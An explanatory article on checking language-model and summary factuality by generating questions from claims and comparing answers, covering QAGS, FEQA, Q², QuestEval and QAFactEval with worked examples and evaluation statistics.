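# Checking factual claims by asking a language model the questions its own answers imply

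## How a statement becomes a question that can test it

Language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. They learn to do this from very large collections of writing, and their output is fluent whether or not it is true. Researchers call the false or unfounded statements hallucinations. Readers have trouble catching them because an invented date looks just like a correct one.

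One way to catch factual errors is to turn a statement back into a question. A program takes a detail from the statement, such as a date, and writes a question that should have that date as its answer. It puts the question to a system that isn't given the original statement, then compares the system's answer with the original date. Researchers were using this method by 2020 to check machine-written summaries against their source articles, and from 2023 they also used it to check a language model's statements against its own answers. The method is appealing partly because nobody has to know the right answer beforehand.

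### The five steps

Suppose a model has written a short biography containing the sentence "Ana Ruiz founded the Lisbon clinic in 1931." (Ruiz and her clinic are made up.) The biography is the draft, meaning the text being checked.

1. Choose a claim, which is a single factual statement from the draft.
2. Choose an answer span: the words in the claim that the question should have as its answer.
3. Generate a question from the span and the text around it.
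4. Put the question to an answerer that cannot see the draft.
5. Compare the new answer with the span.

The clinic sentence has three obvious spans, and each yields its own question.

| Answer span | Question |
|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz | Who founded the Lisbon clinic in 1931? |
| the Lisbon clinic | What did Ana Ruiz found in 1931? |
| 1931 | When did Ana Ruiz found the Lisbon clinic? |

If the answerer replies "1934" to the last question, the check has found a mismatch, and it has found it in the year.

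Working claim by claim matters because a single sentence can mix true and false claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 separate facts per sentence in a set of biographies written by ChatGPT, and about 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Hiding the draft matters too, because a model that can see its earlier hallucination tends to repeat it, as Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) observed in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*.

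*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example, a sentence stating that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. Software that tags names and other fact-bearing words picks out the country, the tournament and the list of years, and each becomes the target of a question. The answers match the sentence on the country and the tournament, but the list of years has 2022 in place of 2006. A second language model, acting as judge, marks the two lists as a mismatch. This locates the problem in the years, whereas a verdict on the whole sentence would have shown only that something in it was wrong.

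### Where the questions come from

Before programs that write questions were used to check facts, they produced reading exercises for schools and practice material for question-answering systems. For years they relied on hand-written grammatical rules for rearranging a sentence. *Learning to Ask* (Du, Shao and Cardie, 2017) replaced the rules with a neural network trained on about 70,000 sentence-question pairs from SQuAD, a collection of questions that paid workers had written about Wikipedia articles. The network estimated P(question | sentence), the probability of each possible question given the sentence. Its input did not mark which part of the sentence to ask about. That is tolerable in a reading exercise, but checking a fact requires knowing which detail the question tests and what answer to expect.

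That same spring, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Question Generation from Text*, supplied the missing input, the answer. Their network received the sentence with a tag on every word: one tag for the word that begins the answer, another for words that continue it, and a third for everything else. To ask about the clinic, "the" would carry the opening tag, "Lisbon" and "clinic" the continuing tag, and the remaining words the third. The network now estimated P(question | sentence, answer), which is called answer-conditional question generation. Removing the answer tags cut its BLEU-4 score from 10.13 to 2.98. BLEU-4 measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how many short runs of words a generated question shares with one a person wrote. Even so, human raters gave the best version an average of only 2.18, on a scale where 2 meant borderline and 3 meant good.

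Question generators can be trained on existing question-answering data. Each example in a reading-comprehension dataset such as SQuAD contains a passage, a question and an answer. A question-answering system learns to produce the answer from the passage and question, while a question generator learns to produce the question from the passage and answer. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) points out that any question-answering dataset can be used in both ways. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) wrote each training example as a single string containing the answer, a marker, the news article, another marker and finally the question, which the model learned to produce from the text before it.

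A generator of this kind learns to imitate the questions people ask about a passage, which is not quite the same as learning to ask good test questions. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Comprehension by Text-to-Text Neural Question Generation*, tried to address this by passing each generated question to a question-answering system and rewarding the generator when that system answered correctly. A generator could earn the reward by putting the answer into the question, so they blocked it from copying answer words out of the passage. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Neural Question Generation using Answer Separation*, found part of the answer in 24.0 percent of the questions from an earlier generator. They reduced this to 9.5 percent by giving their own generator the passage with a blank in place of the answer (for the year question, "Ana Ruiz founded the Lisbon clinic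 in ___") and supplying the answer separately.

Large language models then made the special training optional. According to *FairytaleQA Translated* (2024), earlier researchers fine-tuned small or medium-sized models on question data, whereas later ones could describe the task to a general model in words and add a few examples. In *Comparison of Large Language Models for Generating Contextually Relevant Questions* (2024), researchers gave three general models an instruction, an answer and its context, and asked for one question. Prompting also allowed less rigid procedures. Dhuliawala and colleagues show the model sample texts with suitable checking questions, then let it phrase its own without marking an answer span. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), ask a model for questions to which a given claim might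 have been the answer. Small trained generators are still used because they run on cheaper hardware, and Gupta and colleagues used one in 2025.

Two faults can spoil a question, however a program writes it. An under-specified question, such as "Who founded the clinic?", has too little detail to pick out one answer. Answer leakage occurs when the question, or other text the answerer sees, reveals the expected answer, as in "Did Ana Ruiz found the Lisbon clinic in 1931?" Some methods risk leakage by design. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes one that writes a yes/no question for every factual concept in a sentence, and a yes/no question almost always has to name the detail it tests.

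### What a mismatch means

The answer "1934" means different things depending on where the answerer got it.

If the answerer reads a source, such as a printed history of the clinic, a mismatch means that the draft departs from that source, unless the answerer has misread it. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, distinguish two ways a summary can depart from its source. In their example, an article reports an earthquake in northern Italy. A faulty summary places it in central Italy, which contradicts the article, and adds that at least seven people died, which the article neither supports nor contradicts. When asked where the earthquake happened, an answerer reading the article should name a different place from the one in the summary. When asked about the deaths, it should find no answer, which is why Scialom and colleagues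 let their answerer reply that a question is unanswerable.

An answerer that relies on memory has no document to consult and uses only what the model learned in training. Often it is the same model that wrote the draft. If the biography gives "1931" for an event and the new answer is "1934", at least one date is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which. The draft may have been right, so a program that replaces old answers with new ones can introduce errors as well as remove them.

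The remaining option is an answerer that uses search. Some search-based checks skip the question and work from the claim itself. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), another survey, describes one that extracts claims, writes search queries for them and judges each claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable from the pages it retrieves. With search, a mismatch means that the draft conflicts with the retrieved pages, but those pages may be wrong, concern a different Ana Ruiz or leave the matter out. Min and colleagues examined 30 statements that human annotators had marked as unsupported by Wikipedia, which gives some sense of how often the reference work is the problem. The statements came from PerplexityAI, a model with a search engine attached. For seven of them, the annotators had needed the whole page to find the error, often because Wikipedia did not mention something it would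 probably have mentioned if true. In one case Wikipedia contradicted itself and was wrong.

### Agreement and truth

All of these checks measure consistency, which is agreement between two answers or between an answer and a text. Wang and colleagues state that their method compares a summary with its article, and they note that an article used as its own summary would get the highest possible score. It would get that score even if it were full of mistakes. If a clinic opened in 1934 but its history gives the year as 1931, a draft that repeats 1931 passes.

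Memory can cause the same difficulty less visibly. A model that learned the wrong year from a widely copied web page may write it in the draft and repeat it when questioned. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish such stable errors from confabulations, which are wrong claims that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. Their method looks for confabulations, and they say it does not guarantee factuality. Gupta and colleagues are more optimistic. They treat consistent answers as a sign that a statement rests on the training data, and they assume that the training data reflect knowledge of the world. That assumption fails wherever the data repeat a mistake.

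Disagreement is therefore more conclusive than agreement. When a question has exactly one right answer, two different answers prove that at least one is wrong. Two matching answers can both be wrong, so they are evidence of truth only to the extent that the answerer tends not to make the same mistakes as the draft. Researchers have to measure how often it does by experiment.

### How researchers score the checks

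Researchers test a check by running it on claims that people have already marked as correct or incorrect. Most checks give each claim a score, which is higher for claims that look more trustworthy. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the check scores a random correct claim above a random incorrect one. Suppose two correct claims score 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The correct claim scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect claim, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

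Other researchers report the area under the precision-recall curve. When the aim is to find errors, precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong claims that the check flags. The curve shows how precision changes as the check flags more claims. Unlike AUROC, this area depends heavily on how many of the claims are wrong. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) shows why with a small example that also applies here. If a check flags 60 percent of wrong claims and 40 percent of correct ones, then among 20 claims of which 10 are wrong, it flags 6 wrong and 4 correct, for a precision of 0.6. If only 5 of the 20 are wrong, the same check flags 3 wrong and 6 correct, and its precision drops to 0.33.

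For the same reason, guessing does not always score 0.5 on this measure. It scores P / (P + N), where P is the number of wrong claims and N is the number of correct ones. That is 0.09 when there is one error for every ten correct claims, and 0.7 when seven claims in ten are wrong. Gupta and colleagues report areas of 0.73 on a set of short factual questions and 0.86 on a set of biographies, using the same language model. Without the share of errors in each set, readers can't tell from these two areas which set the check did better on.

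FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced, measures how accurate a model's writing is, not how good a check is. The name refers to both a set of prompts and a score. The prompts begin "Tell me a bio of" and ask for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. The set also includes 500 more people, for whom no human verdicts exist. To compute the score, annotators or a program split each biography into single facts, count the share that Wikipedia supports, and average the shares over all the biographies the model agreed to write. Human annotators gave InstructGPT 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 and PerplexityAI 71.5, all models of 2022 and 2023. The score measures support from Wikipedia, which is not the same as truth. It also ignores omissions, so a biography of two safe sentences can score higher than a full one, and a model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure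 people.

Because human annotation cost about four dollars per biography, Min and colleagues also built automatic versions, in which a language model labels each fact true or false. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's biographies from memory, the score was 82.1 percent, nearly double the human figure. When ChatGPT was given passages from Wikipedia, the score was 47.6 percent. Min and colleagues also tried the procedure described in this section, generating a question about each fact and comparing the answer with the expected one. It did worse than asking directly whether the fact was true or false, and they attributed this to their lack of control over the questions.

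## 2020: Questions written from a summary and answered from its source

Researchers first used generated questions to check facts in machine-written news summaries. Each summary comes with its source article, so a model can answer the questions from that article. Summaries at the time also needed checking. In *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), researchers compared 200 summaries with their articles by hand and found factual errors in 60. The scores commonly used at the time did not detect such errors.

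### Why word overlap misses factual errors

The usual score was ROUGE, which appeared in more than 95 percent of the 111 summarization papers that *FFCI* (2020) surveyed. It compares a machine's summary with a reference summary, normally one that a person wrote for the same article. ROUGE-1 counts the single words the two share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighboring words they share. BLEU works similarly.

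These scores give every word the same weight. Wang and colleagues give the example of "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and the same sentence with "not" added, which mean opposite things but have a ROUGE-1 score of 0.93 out of 1. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) describes a machine-written summary that said an Indian and Nepalese team had died in an earthquake. In the reference summary, the team was setting out to bring injured earthquake victims to hospital. The machine's summary still overlapped with the reference about as much as accurate summaries did.

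Measuring a summary's word overlap with the article instead of a reference doesn't solve this problem. One article in the same paper reported that the world's oldest person, born on March 5, 1898, had died soon after her 117th birthday. The generated summary read: "The world's oldest person has died on March 5, 1898." Every word of that summary is in the article, while an accurate summary that paraphrases the article has less overlap with it.

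### From coverage to accuracy

Some researchers were already scoring summaries with questions, but they were measuring coverage, or how much of the important content a summary includes. In *A Semantic QA-Based Approach for Text Summarization Evaluation* (2017), Chen, Wu and colleagues used grammatical rules to write about 1,200 questions per topic from the source documents, then counted how many a program could answer from the summary alone.

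Others used fill-in-the-blank questions. Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad (2019), in *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization*, blanked out each name in the reference summary in turn. A line about a football match became "____ beat Burnley 1-0 in the EPL," and the answerer had to find "Arsenal" in the machine's summary. Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, made the blanks from the article, so they needed no reference summary. Their best score, the probability the answerer gave to the right answer, had a correlation of 0.31 with human ratings of relevance, against 0.18 for ROUGE (1 would mean identical rankings).

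Questions written from the article or a reference can expose some false statements. If the summary said Burnley won, the blank would be filled with the wrong name. But such questions miss anything the summary adds. Suppose a summary of Ana Ruiz's biography says that she won a medal, but the biography never mentions one. No question written from the biography will ask about a medal, so the invention goes undetected. A question written from the summary, "What did Ana Ruiz win?", has the answer "a medal" in the summary and no answer in the biography.

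That is why Wang and colleagues write their questions from the summary. A summary of one true but trivial sentence would pass, so they recommend using their score alongside others. *LongSumEval* (2026) applies the same method with large language models and reports two scores. Coverage is the share of questions written from the source that can be answered from the summary. Consistency is based on comparing the answers to questions written from the summary.

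### QAGS

Wang and colleagues named their method QAGS, for Question Answering and Generation for Summarization. They define the consistency of a summary Y with its article X as:

E[ D( p(A | Q, X), p(A | Q, Y) ) ], with Q drawn from p(Q | Y)

Here p(Q | Y) is the probability of each possible question Q given the summary. The term p(A | Q, X) is the probability of each possible answer A when the answerer reads the article, and p(A | Q, Y) is that probability when it reads the summary. D measures how similar the two sets of answer probabilities are. E is the expected value, an average over all possible questions weighted by their probability.

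Averaging over every possible question is impossible, so QAGS approximates the average with a small set of highly probable questions. It also replaces each set of answer probabilities with the single most probable answer. Drawing questions at random would be closer to the formula, but the score would then vary a lot from one draw to the next unless the set was large.

Software first picks 10 names and noun phrases from each summary to serve as answers. A question generator then takes the summary and one answer at a time and produces 10 questions per answer, for a total of 100 candidates. Wang and colleagues built the generator from BART, a general language model, and trained it on questions that crowd workers had written about CNN articles. The generator uses beam search, which builds several questions word by word and keeps the 10 most probable versions at each step.

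Many of the candidate questions are poor. Simple rules remove duplicates and questions of fewer than three words. A question-answering model then tries to answer the rest from the summary. If it finds no answer, or one that differs from the span used to generate the question, the program discards the question. The notes with the code on GitHub describe this round-trip filter as the most important one. The preprint by Wang and colleagues describes a looser version that dropped only questions with no answer. The preprint reports the same results as the published paper, so it isn't clear which version of the filter produced them.

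QAGS keeps the 20 most probable questions that remain, using random sampling to make up the number if there are too few. A BERT model answers each question twice, once from the article and once from the summary. It was trained on SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, and can only copy consecutive words from the text or reply that there is no answer.

The last step compares the two answers to each question by token-level F1 (a token is roughly a word). F1 is twice the number of words the answers share, divided by the total number of words in both. This equals the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with one answer treated as the prediction and the other as the truth. Identical answers score 1, and answers with no words in common score 0. The QAGS score is the average F1 over the 20 questions.

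This method is especially useful for catching errors that recombine true details, like the date in the oldest person's obituary. In one of the paper's examples, a rugby report said that Joel Moon had scored his first try of the season, but the summary credited the try to Kevin Sinfield, another player named in the report. When asked who scored their first try of the season, the answerer gives Moon from the report and Sinfield from the summary.

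The procedure is slow because one summary can require 100 questions, up to 100 trial answers for the filter and 40 final answers. Huang and colleagues list the amount of computation required as a drawback of all methods of this kind.

### FEQA

*FEQA* (Faithfulness Evaluation with Question Answering) appeared at the same 2020 conference as QAGS and also generates questions from the names and noun phrases in a summary. But Durmus and colleagues keep each name or phrase as the expected answer, so their answerer reads only the article. They score each summary sentence separately, again by average F1, and count a reply of "unanswerable" as wrong.

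They trained their question generator on a narrower task. Each training example pairs a plain statement with a question. For instance, "Sally was born in 1958," with the year marked, is paired with "When was Sally born?" Turning the statement into the question mostly requires rearranging words, so they expected the skill to carry over to unfamiliar subjects.

In practice the two methods are more similar than they look. The round-trip filter in QAGS removes questions whose answer from the summary differs from the span, so for most of the remaining questions the summary's answer is the span, or nearly so. The methods still differ in the wording they compare. QAGS compares two answers that the same model picked, while FEQA compares the model's answer with a phrase that grammar software marked, which may be longer or shorter than the one the model would pick.

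### Scoring the London Bridge summary

An example from Wang and colleagues shows how the score behaves. An article reported that Usman Khan had stabbed several people at Fishmongers' Hall in London with a large knife, and that a member of the public had sprayed him with a fire extinguisher. In the machine's summary, a man named Faisal Khan entered a Cambridge University building and attacked people with a knife and a fire extinguisher.

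The paper gives four questions and their answers but no scores. The F1 values below were calculated for this reference using the rules in Hugging Face's *compute score*, a copy of the official SQuAD scoring script on a site that hosts AI models and code. The script ignores capitalization and punctuation and deletes "a," "an" and "the" before counting.

| Question | Answer from article | Answer from summary | F1 |
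|---|---|---|---|
| What did the attacker have? | a large knife | a knife and a fire extinguisher | 2 × 1 / (2 + 4) = 0.33 |
| When did the attack take place? | Friday | Friday afternoon | 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67 |
| What is the attacker's name? | Usman Khan | Faisal Khan | 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.50 |
| Where did the attack take place? | Fishmongers' Hall | Cambridge University building | 0 |

The average is 0.375, which is suitably low for a summary with the wrong name, place and weapons, but the individual scores are odd. "Faisal Khan" is the wrong name, yet it scores 0.50 because the two men share a surname. The answer about weapons scores lower, even though it is right about the knife.

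A correct answer can score no higher than the wrong name. Durmus and colleagues mention a case where one answer was "Donald Trump" and the other "the President of the United States Donald Trump." Calculated the same way, the F1 for that pair is also 0.50, so no cut-off could accept it and reject the pair with Faisal Khan.

QAGS does worse on a second example in its paper. A broadly accurate summary said that archaeologists had used DNA from ancient ibises to find out whether Egyptians domesticated or sacrificed the birds. Asked where the birds were found, the answerer gave "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary. Both answers are correct, but the pair scores 0. On two other questions, the answerer misread the article. Only one of the four printed questions produced a match, so the summary averages 0.25, lower than the London Bridge summary. QAGS uses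 20 questions rather than four, but the example shows how an accurate summary can rank below a badly wrong one.

### Agreement with human judges

To test how well the score works on average, Wang and colleagues collected human judgments on 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 239 summaries of BBC articles from a collection called XSum. Three paid workers judged whether each sentence of a summary was consistent with the article. The summary's human score was the share of its sentences that a majority judged consistent.

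They then calculated the Pearson correlation between human and automatic scores, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, and multiplied it by 100. On this scale, 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship. On CNN/Daily Mail, QAGS reached 54.53, and the best word-overlap score, BLEU-1, reached 29.68. On XSum, QAGS reached 17.49 and ROUGE-1 reached 13.22.

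Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for. For QAGS that is about 30 percent on CNN/Daily Mail and 3 percent on XSum. With 239 summaries, a correlation near 17 has a standard error of about 6 points, so QAGS's lead over ROUGE-1 on XSum could be due to chance, but its lead on CNN/Daily Mail is much too large to be.

XSum is harder partly because each summary is a single sentence that heavily rewords the article. Each reference summary is the opening sentence of the original story. XSum's creators cut that sentence from the article, which often removed details such as first names. Wang and colleagues put it back before people or QAGS read the article. Even then, the workers agreed with each other less often than on CNN/Daily Mail, which limits how closely any automatic score can match their judgments.

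Durmus and colleagues report correlations for FEQA of 32.01 on CNN/Daily Mail and 26.31 on XSum. None of the word-overlap scores they tried correlated significantly on XSum. These figures don't show whether FEQA or QAGS is better, because Durmus and colleagues scored single sentences from a different mix of summarizers and left out sentences copied straight from the article, which are easy to get right.

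Wang and colleagues also varied the parts of QAGS one at a time. The number of questions made a clear difference on CNN/Daily Mail:

| Questions per summary | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation on CNN/Daily Mail | 41.61 | 41.17 | 54.53 | 57.94 |
| Correlation on XSum | 15.63 | 15.49 | 17.49 | 17.74 |

The gain shrank after 20 questions, and many of the generated questions differed by only a few words. Replacing F1 with exact match, which gives 1 for identical answers and 0 for anything else, lowered the correlation on CNN/Daily Mail to 45.97 and left the correlation on XSum about the same, at 18.10. Partial credit is therefore useful on average, even though it also gives some credit to the answer "Faisal Khan".

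Using a better answerer did not improve QAGS. The strongest of three BERT models scored 84.36 on SQuAD and gave a correlation of 51.36 on CNN/Daily Mail, while the weakest scored 75.95 and gave 55.20. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that QAGS is robust to the quality of the answerer. It could also mean that skill at SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia, is a poor predictor of skill at reading news articles.

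### Where the errors came from

An audit of 400 cases, all from XSum summaries, supports the second reading. For each case, Wang and colleagues looked at the question, the answer from the article and the answer from the summary, and noted what had gone wrong.

| Problem | Share of cases | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| The question is nonsensical | 8.75% | Question generator |
| The question is well formed, but the summary does not answer it | 3.00% | Question generator |
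| The question is well formed, but the article does not answer it | 8.25% | Usually the summary |
| The answer from the summary is wrong | 1.75% | Answerer |
| The answer from the article is wrong | 32.50% | Answerer |
| Both answers are right, but F1 fails to match them | 8.00% | Comparison |

Misreadings of the article are by far the largest problem. The same model rarely misread the summaries, and length is an obvious reason, since Durmus and colleagues count an average of 431 tokens in an XSum article and 23 in a summary. These mistakes mostly lower the QAGS scores of accurate summaries, because a correct answer from the summary will usually differ from a mistaken answer from the article.

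The article contained no answer to 8.25 percent of the questions, mostly because the generator had built them on invented details in the summary. If the answerer replies that such a question has no answer, the summary correctly scores 0 on it. But the question presents the false detail as fact, and the answerer may accept it. Researchers began to address this problem in 2022.

The nonsensical questions come from the generator, and the round-trip filter can miss them because the answerer may still give the expected answer to a garbled question. The 8 percent of missed matches come from counting words, which later methods replaced with trained models that compare meanings.

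Durmus and colleagues audited 100 of FEQA's questions and also found that the answerer was the weakest part. About 94 percent of the questions were mostly grammatical and suited the expected answer, but the answerer handled only 78 percent correctly. F1 scores were too low for correct answers in 16 percent of cases, twice the share in the QAGS audit. FEQA's longer marked phrases may explain some of that gap, though the two samples are too different to be sure.

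### Tests on other summaries

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reported much weaker results for one-sentence summaries. Question-answering scores had a correlation below 0.2 with human verdicts. An entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, did best, with a correlation between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers suspected that errors had accumulated from step to step. Their question generator had learned from human writing but was given machine-written summaries, and it carried invented details into its questions.

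A larger test followed in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), which used human judgments of 2,250 summaries from several summarizers. Mixing summarizers can inflate a metric's correlation with human judgments. If one summarizer is more accurate than the rest and also writes in a style that scores well, the metric will seem to track accuracy even if it doesn't separate that summarizer's good summaries from its bad ones. The researchers therefore used partial correlations, which remove differences between summarizers and between datasets. The partial correlation with human judgments was 0.06 for QAGS and 0.00 for FEQA, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE-1 and 0.20 for FactCC, an entailment-based check. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) made a smaller comparison, in which DAE, another entailment-based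 check, also agreed with people better than QAGS or FEQA did.

FEQA's fall may be partly because Durmus and colleagues had pooled the output of several summarizers. That can't explain the fall in QAGS, since Wang and colleagues used a single summarizer for each dataset. Even on CNN/Daily Mail alone, the figure for QAGS fell from 0.55 to 0.13. A likelier cause is the kind of summarizer. The original CNN/Daily Mail summaries came from a 2018 system without large-scale pretraining, and *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* found that QAGS did significantly better on systems of that kind than on newer ones. In the same tests, neither QAGS nor FEQA could detect errors in how sentences connect, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person. The researchers suggest that both metrics' question generators had learned mainly from questions about names and things.

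## 2021–2022: Better ways to compare two answers and discard bad questions

Audits of QAGS and FEQA had shown that counting shared words often rejects correct answers because their wording differs. In 2021 and 2022, researchers replaced the count with models trained to judge meaning. They also changed how programs discard bad questions and score questions that the source doesn't answer, and those changes mattered about as much as replacing the count.

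### Three hard pairs

Three pairs of answers from the news stories in the previous section show what a comparison method has to cope with.

| Question | Answer from source | Answer from draft | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was the world's oldest person born? | March 5, 1898 | 1898 | Match |
| Where were the birds found? | six separate catacombs | ancient Egypt | Match |
| What is the attacker's name? | Usman Khan | Faisal Khan | Mismatch |

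Exact match rejects all three pairs, which is correct only for the names. Token F1, the word-overlap score used in QAGS, gives 0.50 to the dates, 0 to the places and 0.50 to the names. It therefore gives a correct year the same score as the wrong man's name, and a correct place a lower score than either.

Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, compared answers with an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another. Their method, also called Q², checks a chatbot's reply against the passage it was supposed to use. A bare answer such as "1898" asserts nothing for an entailment model to evaluate, so Q² puts the question in front of each answer. For example, the model compares "Where were the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed? Los Angeles" with the same question followed by "LA". The answer from the passage always comes first. Identical answers score 1 without being run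 through the model. Otherwise, the pair scores 1 if the passage's answer implies the reply's and 0 if it contradicts it. If the model finds neither, Q² uses token F1.

If the model's judgments match a careful reader's, the dates score 1, because being born on March 5, 1898 implies being born in 1898. If the dates are swapped, the score drops to 0.50, because a source that gives only the year doesn't imply the full date. The lower score is reasonable, since the draft has added a day and a month without support. The two names contradict each other and score 0. The places still fail with a score of 0, because "six separate catacombs" doesn't imply "ancient Egypt" without knowledge of where the catacombs are, and the phrases share no words.

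QuestEval deals with wording differently. Scialom and colleagues point out that "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" have a token F1 of 0. Answerability, the probability that the text contains any answer to the question, avoids this problem because it ignores wording. Their paper uses answerability only to measure coverage and keeps token F1 for consistency, since a text can answer a question incorrectly. But their released code lists three scores: answerability, token F1 and BERTScore. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) describes QuestEval as averaging the three. BERTScore represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, pairs the most similar words in the two answers and measures how close they are.

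The average doesn't solve the problem of the two Khans. The article names the attacker, so answerability should be close to 1. With a token F1 of 0.50, the average is about 0.50 even if BERTScore adds nothing, and it probably adds something because half the name is identical. The correct date scores about the same. The places have a token F1 of 0, so they can score at most 0.67, and probably score less than the wrong name.

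*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used a learned score called LERC. Its designers trained it on 40,000 human ratings, from 1 to 5, of how similar two answers are. LERC takes the question, the source passage and both answers as input. This gives it the best chance of comparing the places correctly, because if the article says that the catacombs are in Egypt, the input includes that sentence. It should also rate the dates as similar and the names as different, because people would.

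LERC's actual scores vary widely for answers that mean the same thing but share no words. Deutsch and Roth (2022), in *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, give examples with the scores converted to a scale of 0 to 1. "EU" and "European Union" score 0.84, "the child" and "toddler" score 0.45, and "Luis Enrique's side" and "Barcelona" score 0.18. Recognizing the last match requires knowing which football team Luis Enrique managed.

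Whether two answers match also depends on the question. Usman Khan and Faisal Khan are different answers to "What is the attacker's name?" but the same answer to "What is the attacker's surname?" A full date and its year are equivalent answers to a question about the year of birth, but the year alone doesn't answer a question about the day. "Ancient Egypt" is a fair answer to "Where were the birds found?" but a poor one to "What kind of tomb were they in?" Exact match and token F1 compare only the words in the answers, so they give a pair the same score whatever the question.

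### How often the comparisons are right

Deutsch and Roth collected 600 pairs of answers and marked by hand whether the two answers in each pair meant the same thing. A third of the pairs came from FEQA and the rest from QAEval, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary a machine's summary covers. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each comparison method classified correctly.

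| Method | FEQA, news summaries | QAEval, news summaries | QAEval, 2008 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the more common verdict | 56.5 | 78.5 | 51.5 |
| Exact match | 76.0 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| Token F1 | 91.0 | 79.5 | 84.0 |
| BERTScore | 82.5 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| LERC | 88.5 | 88.0 | 85.0 |

These figures slightly overstate accuracy, because Deutsch and Roth chose each method's cut-off to maximize accuracy on the same pairs. LERC was the only method that came first or statistically tied for first in all three columns. Token F1 did well with FEQA, probably because summarizers of the time copied heavily from the article, so correct answers usually shared its words. QAEval's reference summaries are in people's own words, and with QAEval, token F1 was barely more accurate on the news summaries than always giving the more common verdict, though it came within a point of LERC on the 2008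 summaries.

Better comparison did not make FEQA better at checking whole summaries. Its correlation with human judgments of faithfulness was 0.20 with token F1, 0.18 with LERC and 0.17 with exact match. Deutsch and Roth also tried a version of QAEval that skipped the comparison and counted every answerable question as correct. This version statistically tied with the best ones on the news summaries. They attribute the tie to the summaries' high consistency, which human raters scored 4.7 out of 5 on average. With so few wrong answers to catch, a better comparison method has little room to improve the results.

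### The round-trip filter

A comparison is useless if the question was about something else. Suppose a draft says that Ana Ruiz founded the Lisbon clinic in 1931 and the Porto clinic in 1936. The round-trip filter works like this:

1. Software selects a span, in this case "1936".
2. The generator writes a question for it: "When did Ana Ruiz found the clinic?"
3. The answerer reads the draft, not the source, and replies "1931".
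4. The reply differs from the span, so the program discards the question.

The question "When did Ana Ruiz found the Porto clinic?" would have passed the filter even if the draft had the wrong year, because the filter tests only whether the question fits the draft.

Programs differ in how closely the reply must match the span. Q² requires an exact match. To avoid losing too many spans, it generates five questions per span and keeps the most probable question that passes. When Honovich and colleagues generated only one question per span, the share of chatbot replies with at least one usable question fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

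*TRUE* (2022), a comparison of consistency checks, rebuilt Q² with larger models and relaxed the filter. It accepted a question if the token F1 between the reply and the span reached 0.54, a threshold tuned on separate data. Fabbri and colleagues set theirs at 0.60 after looking through examples. Both thresholds accept the reply "Khan" for the span "Usman Khan" (F1 of 0.67), which would fail an exact match, but reject "Faisal Khan" (0.50).

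When the filter discards a question, its span goes unchecked unless another question about the same span survives. If the generator can't write a usable question about the Porto clinic, an incorrect 1936 goes undetected. When Kamoi and colleagues tested QuestEval and QAFactEval, they counted such spans as correct, since the method had found no error in them. QuestEval leaves fewer spans unchecked because it writes several questions for each.

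Sometimes Q² has no valid question left for a reply. This happened with 6 to 8 percent of the replies that Honovich and colleagues had selected as clearly consistent or inconsistent, and with about 20 percent of randomly chosen replies, many of which were small talk. Pronouns caused some of the failures, as in a reply beginning "he won an album", where "he" is identified only earlier in the conversation. When no valid question is left, Q² runs its entailment model on the whole reply and gives it a score of 1, 0.5 or 0.

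Filtering still helps when the goal is an overall score. When Fabbri and colleagues removed the filter from QAFactEval, its accuracy fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent. But a reader who wants to know which details are wrong also needs to know which ones the program skipped.

### When the source has no answer

Q² scores a question 0 if the source doesn't answer it. QuestEval's published formula does the same, because the reply "unanswerable" shares no words with the span. The averaged version applies a more gradual penalty, because answerability is the model's estimated probability that the text contains an answer.

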